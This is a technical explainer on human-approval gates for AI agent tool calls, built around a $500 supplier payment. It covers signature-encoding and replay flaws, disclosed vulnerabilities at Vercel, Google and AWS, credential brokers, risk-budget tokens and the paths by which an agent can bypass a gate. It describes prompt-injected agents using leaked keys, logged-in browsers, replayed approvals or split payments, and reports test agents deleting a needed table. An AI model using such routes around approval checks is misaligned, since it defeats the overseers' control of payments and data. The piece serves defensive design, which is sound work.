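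Checking the arguments a second time can also change them. Suppose the payment tool's schema converts dollars to cents. The first check turns 500 into 50,000, and the user approves 50,000 cents. Converting the approved value again would give 5,000,000 cents, or $50,000. The current AI SDK therefore keeps the model's original input, converts that on the second check, and refuses the call if the result differs from what the user approved. As a side effect, the original input stays in the stored messages and in the data sent to the browser, so a confidential field that the schema strips out still appears in both.

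Vercel's WorkflowAgent, the part of the library for work that must survive interruptions, also had its own copy of the code that collects approvals from messages. Someone who repairs the original can forget to update such a copy. Vercel deleted it and made WorkflowAgent use the shared checks, according to NewReleases' *github vercel/ai ai@7.0.0-canary.170*. Complete mediation requires the check on every route by which a call can resume, and a shared function makes it harder to overlook a route.

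A later repair, in version 7.0.19, dealt with calls to tools that don't exist. When the library looked up certain unknown tool names, JavaScript returned a built-in function, which could let a call skip validation. A code comparison by Socket shows that the library now ignores these built-in entries and treats the names as unknown.

### Two sets of fields with the same code

An HMAC protects a string of bytes, so the server first has to turn the fields into a string. Until July 2026, the AI SDK wrote the fields one after another with a newline between them. But a tool's name or a call's identifier can itself contain a newline, and then the string no longer shows where one field ends and the next begins. Two abstract pairs of fields show the problem, with ⏎ standing for a newline:

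```
First field    Second field    Joined by newlines    Written as JSON
a⏎b            c               a⏎b⏎c                 ["a\nb","c"]
a              b⏎c             a⏎b⏎c                 ["a","b\nc"]
```

The two pairs differ, but joining the values in each pair gives the same string and therefore the same HMAC. A code that the server issued for the first pair is also valid for the second. A longer key or a stronger hash would not fix this, because the difference is lost before the HMAC is computed.

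Since version 7.0.36, described in NewReleases' *github vercel/ai ai@7.0.36*, the library has written the fields as JSON. JSON puts each field in quotation marks and replaces a newline inside a field with a backslash and the letter n. This makes the encoding injective, so different lists of fields always produce different strings. The string also starts with a prefix that marks its purpose and version, so a code for another kind of data can't pass as an approval.

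An approval may still be waiting when an operator installs the new version, so the library accepts a code in the old format, but only if no field contains a newline. This is safe because the code in version 7.0.19 covered four fields joined by three newlines. With no newlines inside the fields, the string has exactly three and can be split into four fields in only one way. A string built from fields that do contain a newline has at least four, so it can't match.

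The ambiguity probably never put the amount or the payee at risk, because the arguments enter the string as a SHA-256 hash whose encoding contains no newlines. If the hash comes last, as the order of the function's parameters suggests, the final newline always marks where it starts. A misreading could then affect only the identifiers and the tool's name.

The AI SDK also puts the arguments in a canonical form by sorting their keys before hashing. With sorting alone, two different approvals could still produce the same string, so a token also needs the injective encoding.

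### Whether a signed approval works twice

The AI SDK's documented checks don't stop a genuine signed approval from being used more than once. The signature covers the approval's identifier, the call's identifier, the tool's name and a hash of the arguments. None of these changes when someone presents the approval again, and the signature doesn't cover an expiry time. Vercel's setup instructions ask for a random secret shared by all servers but not for a database, so one server cannot tell whether another has already used the approval. The AI SDK page *AI_InvalidToolApprovalSignatureError* lists a missing signature, changed arguments and a changed secret as common causes of a refusal, but does not list reuse.

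The library collects the tool results in the last tool message of the conversation, presumably to skip calls that have already run. This can keep an ordinary browser from accidentally repeating the $500 transfer, but the client supplies the conversation, including the record of what has run. Socket's comparison shows only the code around each change, so there could be a consumption store elsewhere in the library. Such a store would still need a place to keep its data between requests, which the standard setup doesn't provide.

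The TanStack team, which makes another library for building such applications, states the same limit explicitly. In the basic mode that TanStack's *Approval Flow Processing Architecture* describes, the server checks the returned answers, any edited arguments and several hashes before it runs anything. But it rebuilds the list of pending approvals from the client's history, so the team does not promise replay protection or exactly-once execution. Keeping the state on the server is optional.

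An application can add the missing record itself by having the payment tool save the call's identifier in a consumption store before it pays, then send the identifier to the bank as the idempotency key. This works only if the secret is set, because a client then can't change the identifier without invalidating the code. Without the secret, the client chooses the identifier, so the store doesn't prevent replays.

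The store doesn't prevent semantic replay, because a repeated request from the model has a new identifier. As with EMILIA, the user then has to notice that the new prompt is for the same payment. Vercel suggests telling the model not to retry a call the user has refused, but that instruction doesn't cover an approved call whose result was lost.

Because approvals have no expiry time, one from July still verifies in October unless the developer has changed the secret, the tool or the policy. Changing the secret invalidates old approvals, but it also invalidates those still waiting for an answer unless the developer accepts both the old and new secrets for a time.

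### Google's three missing comparisons

Four other flaws from the same summer let tools run that the model had not called. trackr.live's *CoreBreak* groups them as the same missing check at three vendors. Each has a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly disclosed flaw.

Google's flaw was in its Agent Development Kit, or ADK, where a developer can require a user's confirmation before a particular tool runs, for example one that reimburses an employee. ADK records a session as a list of events, and the user's confirmation is one of them. Someone able to insert events into that list could run tools by forging a confirmation, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an entry in the United States government's National Vulnerability Database. ADK had left out three comparisons:

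- It didn't check that the tool was registered to the agent about to run it. An agent that only reads invoices has no payment tool, and a confirmation shouldn't give it one.
- It didn't check that the tool required confirmation. ADK has no reason to ask about other tools, so a confirmation for one of them can't be the answer to a real question.
- It didn't compare the confirmed arguments with the original call in the history. If the model proposed $500, a confirmation for $5,000 should fail.

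Google released the repaired version, ADK for Python 2.5.0, on 16 July, according to trackr.live. The comparison of arguments is only as reliable as the original call, which is in the same history as the confirmation, so an outsider who could write both could make them match. The release reportedly also rejects function calls in user-written events, which prevents anyone who can write only as a user from forging the original call. That check can't stop an intruder who can change the stored history and choose each event's author.

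Google rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, assuming that an attacker needs no account or special rights. That assumption applies to an application that lets its clients supply the history. Where only the application can write to the session store, an attacker would first have to break into the store. None of the three comparisons checks whether a confirmation has already been used. A confirmation that matches the $500 call will match it again if reused, so an operator who needs exactly one transfer still needs a record of used confirmations.

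### Tool calls that the caller supplied

The harness in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a managed service in which a customer configures an agent's tools and sends it messages. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, disclosed in *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) that until the end of July, a logged-in caller could supply a tool call that the harness ran without requiring an approval or consulting the model. This alternate path also skipped the security controls attached to the model's turn. A caller with permission to message an agent could therefore choose its tools' arguments. The damage was limited to what the customer's configured tools could do.

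AWS now checks the final message of each request before the request reaches the loop that runs tools, and rejects the request if the caller has put a tool call in that message. This is simpler than Vercel's and Google's repairs because the server doesn't have to work out whether the call is genuine. A tool call should come from the model, so the service can refuse every one that a caller supplies in that position. AWS made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

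Developers who use Strands Agents, Amazon's open-source toolkit, have to provide the protection themselves. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* explains that an agent treats its history as trusted input, and that the Python version directly runs a tool call at the end of that history. Developers should therefore build the history from the application's own records, or from storage that only the application can write to. For the $500 transfer, the server would keep the conversation, and the browser would send only the user's new text, or a yes or no with the approval's identifier. The server would then have its own copy of the proposed call to run and a place to mark the approval as used, which the standard AI SDK setup lacks.

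For applications that have to accept history from outside, Strands supplies a short function that removes tool calls from the end of the history until the last message has none. It has to repeat the check after each removal because, once a message is deleted, the new last message may also contain a tool call.

Removing the calls prevents direct execution, but false statements elsewhere in the history still reach the model. For example, an invented tool result might state that the firm has verified the supplier's new account number. The model could then propose the transfer itself in a genuine tool call. The user would still have to approve the transfer at a gate, but the request would have a plausible reason behind it. AWS's repair doesn't address this either, since it covers only tool calls in the final message.

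### One-time authorizations in Vercel's relay

Vercel's harness packages let an application run a coding agent (OpenAI's Codex or the open-source OpenCode) in a sandbox, which limits what the agent's code can reach. Some tools, such as those that look up secrets or deploy software, run outside the sandbox on the host. A relay passes requests for these tools from the sandbox to the host.

The relay identified permitted programs by a feature that untrusted code in the sandbox could also have, so that code could use the host's tools without the model calling them. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* covers the flaw in the package for Codex, and NVD's *CVE-2026-64651 Detail* covers the one in the package for OpenCode. Exploiting either flaw required Linux, an active session with at least one host tool, and untrusted code already running in the sandbox, such as a malicious dependency. The vendor-side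 severity rating was 6.3 out of 10 for each.

Vercel removed the old test entirely. The relay now requires an authorization that comes from a tool call by the model, as observed by the bridge between the sandbox and the host. If the payment tool were on the host, the $500 transfer would go like this:

1. The model calls the payment tool with $500 and the supplier's account. The bridge sees the call, which creates a short-lived authorization for exactly this tool and these arguments.
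2. A program in the sandbox sends the matching request to the relay. The relay uses up the authorization and passes the request to the host.
3. A second identical request fails because no authorization is left. A request for $5,000 fails because there never was one.

A relay can enforce single use by keeping a list of outstanding authorizations and deleting each one when it is used. This fails more safely than keeping a list of used nonces. If a restart wipes the list of outstanding authorizations, the relay refuses some valid requests and the agent has to ask again, whereas losing a list of used nonces lets the gate accept tokens that have already been used.

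The flaw is fixed in version 1.0.29 of the Codex package and version 1.0.28 of the OpenCode package. The description of CVE-2026-64650 mistakenly names the OpenCode package. The correct name, @ai-sdk/harness-codex, appears in the product field reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-64650*. An operator who searches only for the name in the description could therefore leave the Codex package unpatched.

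Each of these authorizations corresponds to a call by the model, not to a person's decision. A call caused by a prompt injection gets one, and so does a repeat of the $500 transfer after a lost acknowledgement. A payment tool on the host therefore needs its own check that a person approved the transfer and that the approval has not been used before.

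## Keeping the credential away from the agent

Checking for a person's approval stops an unapproved transfer only if the agent has no other way to pay. If the agent can read the bank's API key, a secret string that identifies the customer's software, it can send the $500 order directly to the bank, which has no information about approvals. A prompt injection that gets the agent to do this bypasses the gate, so it doesn't have to defeat the signatures or the consumption store.

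Keys easily end up within an agent's reach. When a user pastes one into a chat, copies may remain in the conversation history, logs, the agent's memory and error messages, as *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) explains. An audit reported in *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for agents in healthcare, found keys in shell startup files, workspace settings and configuration files that every user of the machine could read. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 17,022 add-on skills for agents, 520 of which leaked credentials in an exploitable way.

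### A broker that adds the key

The usual remedy is a broker, a separate program that holds the key and uses it on the agent's behalf. In *Caging the Agents*, each agent runs in its own container, and a second container beside it holds the keys. The agent sends its request, without a key, to an address on the same machine. The second container adds the key, forwards the request and returns the response.

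An attacker who takes over the agent can't copy the key but can still send requests through the broker. If the broker forwards every payment order, the agent can pay the supplier without an approval, just as it could if it held the key. The container in *Caging the Agents* restricts destinations, request rates and request sizes, but an unapproved $500 transfer can stay within all three limits. To close this path, the broker has to check the approval itself or accept payment orders only from the gate.

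Kenney and colleagues, who work for Corvic AI, tested only whether their company's own vault keeps the key hidden. In the tests, run on 27 September 2026, code in the vault's sandbox made an authenticated request to GitHub, a code-hosting service, although the code contained no key. They found no key in the sandbox's 20 environment variables or in 12 common file locations. They also sent requests to three outside services that return whatever they receive, and no key came back. All 16 checks had the expected result.

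One connection failed because the vault put the key in a header while the service expected it in the web address, but the failure exposed nothing. Sixteen checks are too few to estimate a failure rate. Kenney and colleagues estimate, on their own 25-point scale, that the vault lowers the risk score for pasted keys from 25 to 4, but the score for connections with excessive rights only from 20 to 15. If a key has the right to empty an account, the agent can still use it to do so without seeing the key.

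### SUDP: unlocking the secret for one operation

The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, or SUDP, requires an approval for each use of the secret. Yu and colleagues call the common practice "authorization by exposure", because operators let an agent act by giving it a reusable secret. In SUDP the agent only requests an operation. The user approves it, and a broker called the custodian carries it out. The $500 transfer goes like this:

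1. The agent writes its usual request to the bank, with a placeholder where the API key would go.
2. Software outside the agent's control converts the request to a canonical operation. The custodian creates a nonce, adds it to a list of outstanding nonces and sends both to the user's phone.
3. The phone shows the transfer. The user confirms with a fingerprint, and the phone signs the operation and the nonce together.
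4. The phone sends the custodian a grant, which is SUDP's token. It contains the operation, the nonce, the signature and a key that unlocks the custodian's storage.
5. The custodian removes the nonce from its list. It then checks the expiry time, checks that the operation names it as the redeemer, and verifies the signature.
6. The custodian unlocks the API key, sends the transfer to the bank and returns only the result to the agent.

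The operation, o, specifies the kind of action, the secret to use, the amount and payee, the redeemer, the expiry time and the permitted number of executions. With r for the nonce and ‖ joining values as before, the phone signs

```
β = SHA-256( label ‖ r ‖ SHA-256(o) )
```

where the label is a fixed string that marks the purpose of the hash. The custodian recomputes β from the operation it received, so the signature fails if anyone has changed the operation.

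The unlocking key in step 4 distinguishes SUDP from an ordinary vault. The custodian encrypts its secrets under a key K and stores K only in encrypted form. Decrypting K requires the unlocking key, W, which the user's phone or security key derives during the same fingerprint check that produces the signature. A thief who copies the custodian's disk therefore can't recover the API key. W must travel over a channel that is encrypted from the phone to the custodian, because anyone who had both W and the disk could decrypt all the secrets.

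SUDP enforces single use with a list of outstanding nonces. If a restart wipes the list, the custodian refuses any outstanding grants, so the list fails as safely as the one in Vercel's relay. A backup custodian with its own list would also refuse a copied grant, because it never issued the nonce. This avoids the double payment that the separate New York and Frankfurt stores allowed in the EMILIA example, unless the operator copies outstanding nonces to both machines. The custodian removes the nonce even if a later check fails, so an attacker might waste a nonce with a false grant, but the user would only have to confirm again.

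The CapLease tests showed that SUDP accepts a fresh grant under the same confirmation, so the custodian still has to send the bank the same idempotency key with both grants.

Users can also sign a standing grant, which allows any number of executions until it expires. Yu and colleagues suggest this for low-risk, frequent operations such as reading an inbox. A standing grant for $500 transfers to the supplier would let an injected agent repeat the payment until the grant expired. The custodian's record of an accepted grant also includes W and lasts as long as the grant is valid, so the secrets can be used without a new fingerprint each time. The documentation for the published custodian library, *sudp 0.2.1*, is stricter and requires a new single-use grant for every redemption.

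### What the SUDP proof covers

Yu and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls the agent and most of the network has only a small chance of getting the custodian to accept an operation that the user didn't sign, or to accept one nonce twice. The chance is at most

```
N · ε_sig + ε_hash + q² / 2^λ
```

Here N is the number of signing credentials the user has enrolled, ε_sig is the chance of forging a signature for one of them, and ε_hash is the chance of finding two inputs with the same hash. The last term covers accidental repeats among q nonces of λ bits each and is negligible when λ is 128.

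The custodian enforces the limit on executions by counting them, not through cryptography. The proof assumes that the count is correct, much as Schrock's models of EMILIA assume a working store, and it covers only one custodian.

Three more assumptions link the signed operation to the actual transfer: the operation includes every field that affects what the bank does, the phone displays the operation faithfully, and the agent cannot add anything important after the user signs. Most of the advisories Santos-Grueiro collected describe failures of this kind, and SUDP would have the same flaw if, for example, the operation named the supplier but the payment software looked up the account number later.

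Yu and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand and leave checking them with a tool such as Tamarin to future work. In 100 runs on one machine, they found that a request through the custodian took 1.21 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.45 for a direct request. A program stood in for the phone, so these times exclude the user's response time, which will be far longer than the protocol's. The accompanying tests check that the implementation follows the protocol but don't include attacks on an agent.

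### Tokens with a maximum charge

SUDP requires a person to approve each operation unless there is a standing grant. The Authority Frontier framework in *Insuring Every Action* lets a policy approve actions within a risk budget. The component that executes the model's proposals accepts a side effect only with a token. Each action goes through three phases.

In the quotation phase, the gate converts the proposal to canonical form, reads the relevant data and calculates a toll. The toll is a cautious estimate of how much more loss the action could cause than a safe alternative, such as saving the payment as a draft for a person to approve. In the binding phase, the gate deducts the toll from the risk budget and issues a token in one indivisible step, so two agents can't spend the same remaining budget. If the budget is too small, the gate falls back to the safe alternative or a person. In the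 commit phase, the executor checks the token and performs the action.

The toll is deducted from the agent's authority, not paid as a fee. It stays deducted even if nothing goes wrong, so an agent can run out of authority without having caused any loss.

In the framework's refund tests, the toll on amounts above $50 is 1.5 × (amount − 50), which gives 675 for $500. If the gate priced the supplier's payment the same way, the token would include these fields:

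| Field | Content | What makes the token fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action hash | Hash of the canonical $500 transfer | Another amount or payee |
| Expiry | 12:10 | A late attempt |
| Maximum toll | 675 | A higher estimated risk at execution |
| Hash of the data read | Hash of the balance, the supplier's account number and the invoice status | A change in any of these |

The token also identifies the safe alternative and the version of the policy. The maximum toll matters when other actions have raised the risk since the quotation. Suppose the gate adds up payments to the same supplier, and the agent makes another payment of $100 after the quotation. The toll on the $600 total is 825, of which the $100 payment accounts for 75. That leaves 750 for the $500 transfer, which is more than its token allows, so the gate has to quote again.

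### An account that changes after quotation

Suppose the user's account holds $1,200 and the invoice is still open:

1. At 12:00 the agent proposes the $500 transfer. The gate reads the balance, the supplier's account number and the invoice status, hashes them, and issues a token that expires at 12:10.
2. At 12:02 a payroll payment takes $900 from the account and leaves $300.
3. At 12:03 the executor receives the token. The transfer still matches the action hash, and the token hasn't expired.
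4. The executor reads the data again. The balance is now $300, so the new hash differs from the one in the token, and the executor refuses the transfer.
5. The gate makes a new quotation from the current data. Since $300 can't cover the transfer, it saves a draft for a person.

A SUDP grant would pass its checks in the same situation, because the signature covers the operation and the nonce but not the account's balance. The bank might still refuse for lack of funds, but it would have no reason to refuse if the supplier had cancelled the invoice at 12:02. SUDP would then rely on the grant's short lifetime.

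The result depends on which data the gate includes in the hash. Suppose the action names the supplier, and the payment software looks up the account number at execution. If a fraudster changes the number on file at 12:02, the action hash stays the same. The gate can stop the payment only if its hash of the data read covers that number. Hashing too much data causes needless refusals. If the hash covers the exact balance and four cents of interest arrive at 12:02, the token fails, although the payment is still safe. A designer could avoid this by hashing whether the balance covers $500 instead of the balance itself.

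This hash doesn't replace an idempotency key. If the acknowledgement of a successful transfer gets lost, the old token fails because the balance has changed. But a new quotation will use the account's current balance of $700, and if the invoice still shows as open, the gate may issue a second token.

Conditions can also change in the short interval between the executor's last reading and the action's effect. If all the data are in a database the operator controls, the executor can check them and make the change in one transaction. For a transfer at an outside bank, the balance can change after the executor reads it and before the bank acts. To close that interval, the bank must check the conditions itself in the same step as the transfer.

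### What the framework's experiments tested

*Insuring Every Action* reports a live test in which three models worked on a Postgres database. One task was to remove a table that looked unused but was still needed, and the other was to delete rows marked as stale. Each model did both tasks five times under each of five settings, for 150 runs in total. One setting had no control, and the other four combined a budget of 500 or 6,500 with one of two ways of handling refusals.

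With a budget of 500 and safe alternatives available, none of the 30 runs caused a loss. Removing the table had a toll of about 6,359, so the gate could never have issued a token for it at that budget. The result shows that the gate calculated correctly and that these models found no way around it, but it is little evidence of how the gate would fare against an attacker who looks for one. The 30 runs include one that had an API failure.

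With a budget of 6,500, the two OpenAI models removed the needed table in all five runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two. Every removal had a valid token. A token in this framework therefore shows only that the risk budget covered the action, not that a person wanted it. An operator who wants a person to decide on each payment has to send every payment to a person, even when the budget covers it.

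The budget is also hard to set. In a replay of 360 recorded runs, no agent carried out the destructive action with a budget of 6,250, but 53% did with 6,500. Releasing half of the agents' weighted authority took a budget of 289 for simulated refunds and 6,457 for the database, a 22-fold difference, so an operator can't reuse one domain's budget in another.

None of the framework's eight stress tests changes the data between quotation and execution, so the design's rule that stops the payment after the payroll debit is untested in these experiments. The live test is also small, with five runs per setting, and the refund results come from a simulator with five scenarios.

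### Sessions, old copies and broad permissions

Hiding the API key doesn't help if the agent controls a browser in which the user is logged in to the bank. The browser holds a session cookie, a temporary secret that the bank accepts in place of the password. The agent can open the payment page and send $500 without going through the broker. *CapSeal* (2026), another broker design, therefore also aims to hide anything that works like the secret, including reusable session tokens.

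A broker can also create this problem by logging in for the agent and returning the bank's whole response, including the cookie. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a response may contain further authority and leave its contents to the operator's policy. Kenney and colleagues didn't test browser tools or sessions, so their 16 successful checks don't cover this route. Operators can give the agent a separate browser profile with no logins and have the broker remove cookies from responses.

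Moving a key into a vault leaves its old copies in place. A key that someone pasted into a chat months ago still works if the bank hasn't revoked it, and the agent may find it in a log. The operator has to get a new key, store it only in the vault and have the bank revoke the old one. SUDP's security properties don't cover logs, crash dumps or copies made outside the protocol.

A broker that keeps the credential perfectly secret can still accept operations that are too broad. Surapani and colleagues call this a confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its own authority for someone who may not be entitled to the action. The stress tests in *Insuring Every Action* include two examples. In one, a tool accepted raw database commands, and the gate treated a command to delete a table as an ordinary external request. It charged a toll of 230 instead of 1,000, so the deletion passed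 under a budget of 500. In the other, the gate would have stopped a $500 refund, but the agent split it into ten $50 coupons. Each coupon was too small to incur a toll, so the full $500 went out.

The repaired gate parses raw commands before pricing them and adds up related payments before releasing any. The repairs worked in the tests, but they cover only the command patterns tested. For the supplier's payment, it is safer to give the broker one operation with a fixed payee and amount than a general tool for sending requests to the bank. The operator can also ask the bank for a key limited to what the task requires, so that a mistake in the broker does less damage.

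The broker is a valuable target because it holds keys for many services. Kenney and colleagues cite a June 2024 disclosure by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, of unauthorized access to secrets that users had stored for their hosted applications. Hugging Face advised affected users to replace those secrets. One intrusion put many credentials in doubt, although the disclosure doesn't establish that the intruders took or used every secret.

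SUDP's encrypted storage protects secrets if the disk is stolen, but not if an attacker controls the custodian while it is working. To make one transfer, the custodian decrypts its whole protected store in memory, where malicious code running in the custodian can read every secret. Yu and colleagues recommend running the custodian in hardware that isolates its memory from the rest of the machine. *CapSeal* likewise assumes that its broker, policy engine and secret store are trustworthy, and *Insuring Every Action* excludes stolen credentials and a compromised executor from its threat model. An intruder who gets the bank's API key from the broker can make payments from another computer without any token, and the operator then depends on the bank to revoke the key.

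## Gates in the agent's software and gates at the target system

Whether somebody can bypass a gate depends on where the gate sits and what other paths lead to the target system, such as a bank. A gate that runs beside the agent never receives a call that an intruder makes to the bank from another computer. A graph of the paths to the bank makes it possible to check whether any of them bypass the gate.

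The graph has a point for each component, credential and interface that could be involved in the payment, such as the agent, a settings file, a password or the bank's payment API. An arrow from one point to another means whoever controls the first can use or change the second. The transfer is the last point. The system is closed if every path from the agent to the transfer passes through the gate, which is complete mediation for a single effect.

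A reviewer can test for closure by deleting the gate from the graph and searching for a path from the agent to the transfer. Any path that remains is an alternate path. A computer can search even a large graph quickly. Drawing the graph is harder, because the search can't find a route through a password that nobody included.

*Faramesh* requires the gate to evaluate every action with an outside effect before it executes, and classifies any route that bypasses the gate as non-conformant. It also assumes that the systems carrying out actions obey the gate's decisions. This assumption excludes alternate paths by definition, so a firm still has to check whether its own bank, browser and databases meet it.

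### Six paths to one transfer

Suppose the user's firm has an agent that helps with its accounts, and its payment software keeps approved transfers in a database until it sends them to the bank. The agent can reach the $500 transfer in six ways:

```
agent → gate → payment API → transfer
agent → settings file with an API key → payment API → transfer
agent → browser logged in to the bank → transfer
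agent → list of due invoices → nightly payment job → transfer
agent → second agent → its payment tool → transfer
agent → database password → table of approved transfers → transfer
```

Deleting the gate removes only the first path. The nightly job is easy to overlook because the agent never touches a payment credential. It marks the supplier's invoice as due, and the job pays with its own key. The firm can remove each of the other five paths or put a gate on it:

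| Path | How to remove it | How to gate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| API key in a file | Revoke the key and give a new one only to the gate | Have the payment API require the approval token as well as the key |
| Browser session | Use a browser profile without a bank login | Have the bank ask the user to confirm each payment on a phone |
| Nightly job | Take away the agent's right to edit the list | Have the job present a token for each payment |
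| Second agent | Take away its payment tool | Send its payments through the same gate and consumption store |
| Database password | Give the agent read-only access | Have the payment software verify a signed approval for each row before sending it |

Removing a path is more reliable than gating it because there is no check to get wrong. The usual obstacle is that the agent seems to need the access. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes the permissions a plan needs from those the task needs. For example, the agent may need to write to the database because its plan includes marking invoices as paid. If the payment software marks them instead, the agent can finish the task with read-only access.

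Gates for browsers and separate programs exist as research systems. Zhou and Zhang describe ceLLMate, which intercepts a browser's web requests, and AgentBound, which confines the processes of tool servers. Both can cover routes that a check on the agent's tool calls would miss. Matching a low-level request to its meaning is difficult, since the gate has to identify which of a bank website's many requests makes the payment.

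If the database also holds the consumption store, the agent can use the database password to delete a used nonce and present the old token again. Deleting the gate from the graph doesn't reveal this path, because the path passes through the gate, which accepts the token. The firm therefore needs a second test that looks for any path from the agent to something the gate relies on, such as the consumption store, the approvers' public keys, the policy, the labels that mark tools as dangerous, or the gate's own code.

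### When the firm adds an integration

Suppose the firm later connects an expenses app that can reimburse suppliers. The gate hasn't changed, but the agent can now send $500 through the app. Each new integration, permission or shared password can add an arrow to the graph and create a new path, so the firm must repeat both tests each time. Deleting an arrow never creates a path, so the firm can skip the tests after taking access away, as long as it hasn't removed one of the gate's checks.

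Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions. Existing tools can also change. For example, an update might let an invoice reader pay the invoices it reads, which adds a path to the graph even if the tool's name and arguments stay the same. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend tying each permission to a particular version of the tool and reviewing the policy when the tool changes.

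A gate that refuses every tool not on its list limits the damage when somebody forgets to update the list. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports that security specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, call this default refusal the most critical pattern for securing agents. The agent cannot use the expenses app until somebody approves the app as a tool. But if the agent can open the app in a browser that the firm allows, the gate never checks the call against its list.

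### Six places for a gate

Surapani and colleagues compare six positions for the gate:

| Position | What the gate can check | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beside the model | Tool name and arguments | Misses tools that the agent reaches another way |
| In the agent framework | The task, earlier steps and helper agents | Covers only that framework |
| Around one tool | That tool's arguments | Misses hidden side effects |
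| At the tool's server or a gateway | The operation, the object and the token | May lack information about the task |
| In a sandbox or the operating system | Files, network connections and processes | Can't judge whether a payment is the right one |
| In the target system | The final operation | Often knows only who holds the credential |

A gate in the agent's software has more information about why the agent wants to pay a supplier than a gate at the bank, which may receive only an amount, a payee and a valid key. But the agent has more ways to bypass the gate in its software, while the gate at the bank covers every route to the account.

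### The Open Agent Passport

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents the Open Agent Passport (OAP), a specification for a gate in the agent framework. Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops the software and ran the tests.

The framework calls a hook, a function that runs before each tool call, and waits for its answer. The hook uses the agent's passport, a signed document that lists what the agent may do and within what limits. For the $500 transfer, it goes through these steps:

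1. It checks that the passport is active and includes payments.
2. It looks up the policy for payments and refuses the call if there is none.
3. It checks that the passport meets the policy's minimum level of identity verification.
4. It compares the amount, the currency and the other arguments with the passport's limits.
5. It returns "allow" or "deny" and signs a record of the decision.

The specification has a third answer, "escalate", which sends the decision to a person, but the reference software doesn't implement it yet. A passport grants standing permission rather than approving a single action. If it allows up to $5,000 per payment, the agent can send the $500 twice, because OAP evaluates each call separately. The example passport includes a daily cap of $25,000, but the published rules can't use stored data, so they can't add up a day's payments on their own. A draft of version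 1.1 adds running totals, but an operator who needs exactly one transfer would still have to add a consumption store.

The check took a median of 53 milliseconds over 1,000 requests, measured at the server and excluding network time. A local version took 174 milliseconds, which Uchibeke attributes to the time needed to start a separate Python process. Either delay is small for a bank payment.

### What zero successes in 879 attempts supports

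APort invited the public to talk a banking agent into making unauthorized transfers and offered $5,000 for beating the hardest level. By March 2026 the test had produced 4,437 authorization decisions in 1,151 sessions. Uchibeke compares the easiest level, which had a permissive policy, with the hardest, which had a restrictive one:

| | Permissive policy | Restrictive policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
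| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Decisions by the policy software | 586 | 1,911 |
| Successful attempts | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

The permissive policy allowed 581 of the 586 calls it received. Seven more successes came from an early period before APort had fully connected the policy software. Of the 200 failed attempts, the policy blocked five, and in the other 195 the model apparently never made the call. The 74.6% success rate therefore mostly measures how often people could persuade the model to make the call.

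The zero is harder to interpret because the paper describes the restrictive policy in two ways. In one, the agent has no capabilities and a limit of $0, so the policy refuses every transfer, including honest ones. The result would then show only that the hook ran and the software worked. In the other, the policy permits transfers to listed recipients within set amounts, which would make the test more meaningful.

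The reasons for refusal don't settle the question. Under the published procedure, an agent without capabilities should get the reason "unknown capability" for every well-formed call. That reason appears 1,453 times across all levels, and malformed calls account for another 150 of the 1,911 refusals at the hardest level. At least 308 refusals at that level must therefore have had some other reason. Either the policy wasn't always empty during the test, or the software runs its checks in a different order from the published procedure.

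Even with a meaningful policy, zero successes don't establish a success rate of zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of 879 failures in a row is (1 − p)^879. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^879 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/879) ≈ 0.0034
```

The result is therefore compatible with an attack success rate of up to 0.34%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 300 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

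The attempts probably weren't independent, because one person could try the same idea many times. If 100 people had made all the attempts, and each person's method either always worked or never did, the bound would rise to about 3%. Participants also chose their own levels, so the two groups may have differed in skill and persistence.

The bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, in which people tried to persuade the agent through conversation. Uchibeke notes that the attacks were weighted toward social engineering rather than attacks on the protocol. In the firm's graph, the test covered the path through the gate. It provides no evidence about paths that use a key in a file, a logged-in browser, a nightly job, a second agent or a database password. OAP also assumes that the framework calls the hook every time, so an attacker who controls the framework can skip the hook.

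Programs that the agent starts can also bypass the hook. The hook can check the command that starts a script, but the script can then contact the bank without making another tool call. Uchibeke cites a warning from the chip maker NVIDIA that an application can no longer monitor what happens once control passes to such a process, and recommends using a sandbox alongside OAP. For the $500 transfer, the sandbox would have to block connections to the bank from everything except the payment tool.

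### Who can bypass each EMILIA class

The EMILIA Protocol draft has three enforcement classes, which differ in where the check happens. Schrock specifies who can get around each one:

| Class | Where the check happens | Who can bypass it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified Execution (strong) | In the system that carries out the action | Only a party that controls that system |
| Gated Middleware (standard) | Between the agent and the credential | An operator who can change the code |
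| Evidence Only (basic) | Nowhere, since the action runs independently of the receipt | Anyone who can start the action |

In the treasury example, under Verified Execution, the treasury system rejects any wire without the required signatures, whichever program sends the request. With Gated Middleware, a separate program checks the signatures and then uses the treasury credential. This protects against a mistaken or prompt-injected agent, but an engineer who can edit the program can remove the check. With Evidence Only, the wire goes out with or without the signatures, and an auditor can later find that its receipt is missing.

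An OAP hook doesn't automatically qualify for the middle class. If the agent's process can read the bank's API key, the hook isn't between the agent and the key, and a script can bypass the hook. Moving the key to a broker that accepts calls only after the hook approves them would fix this.

The same signatures can appear under all three classes, so a receipt needs a label to show which class applied. Schrock requires implementations to put the class in each receipt and forbids them to claim a stronger class than they use. But the reference software doesn't write the label yet, and the draft's example receipt has no field for it. An auditor therefore has to examine the deployment. The draft's formal proofs don't help, because they don't cover a firm's other routes to the bank.

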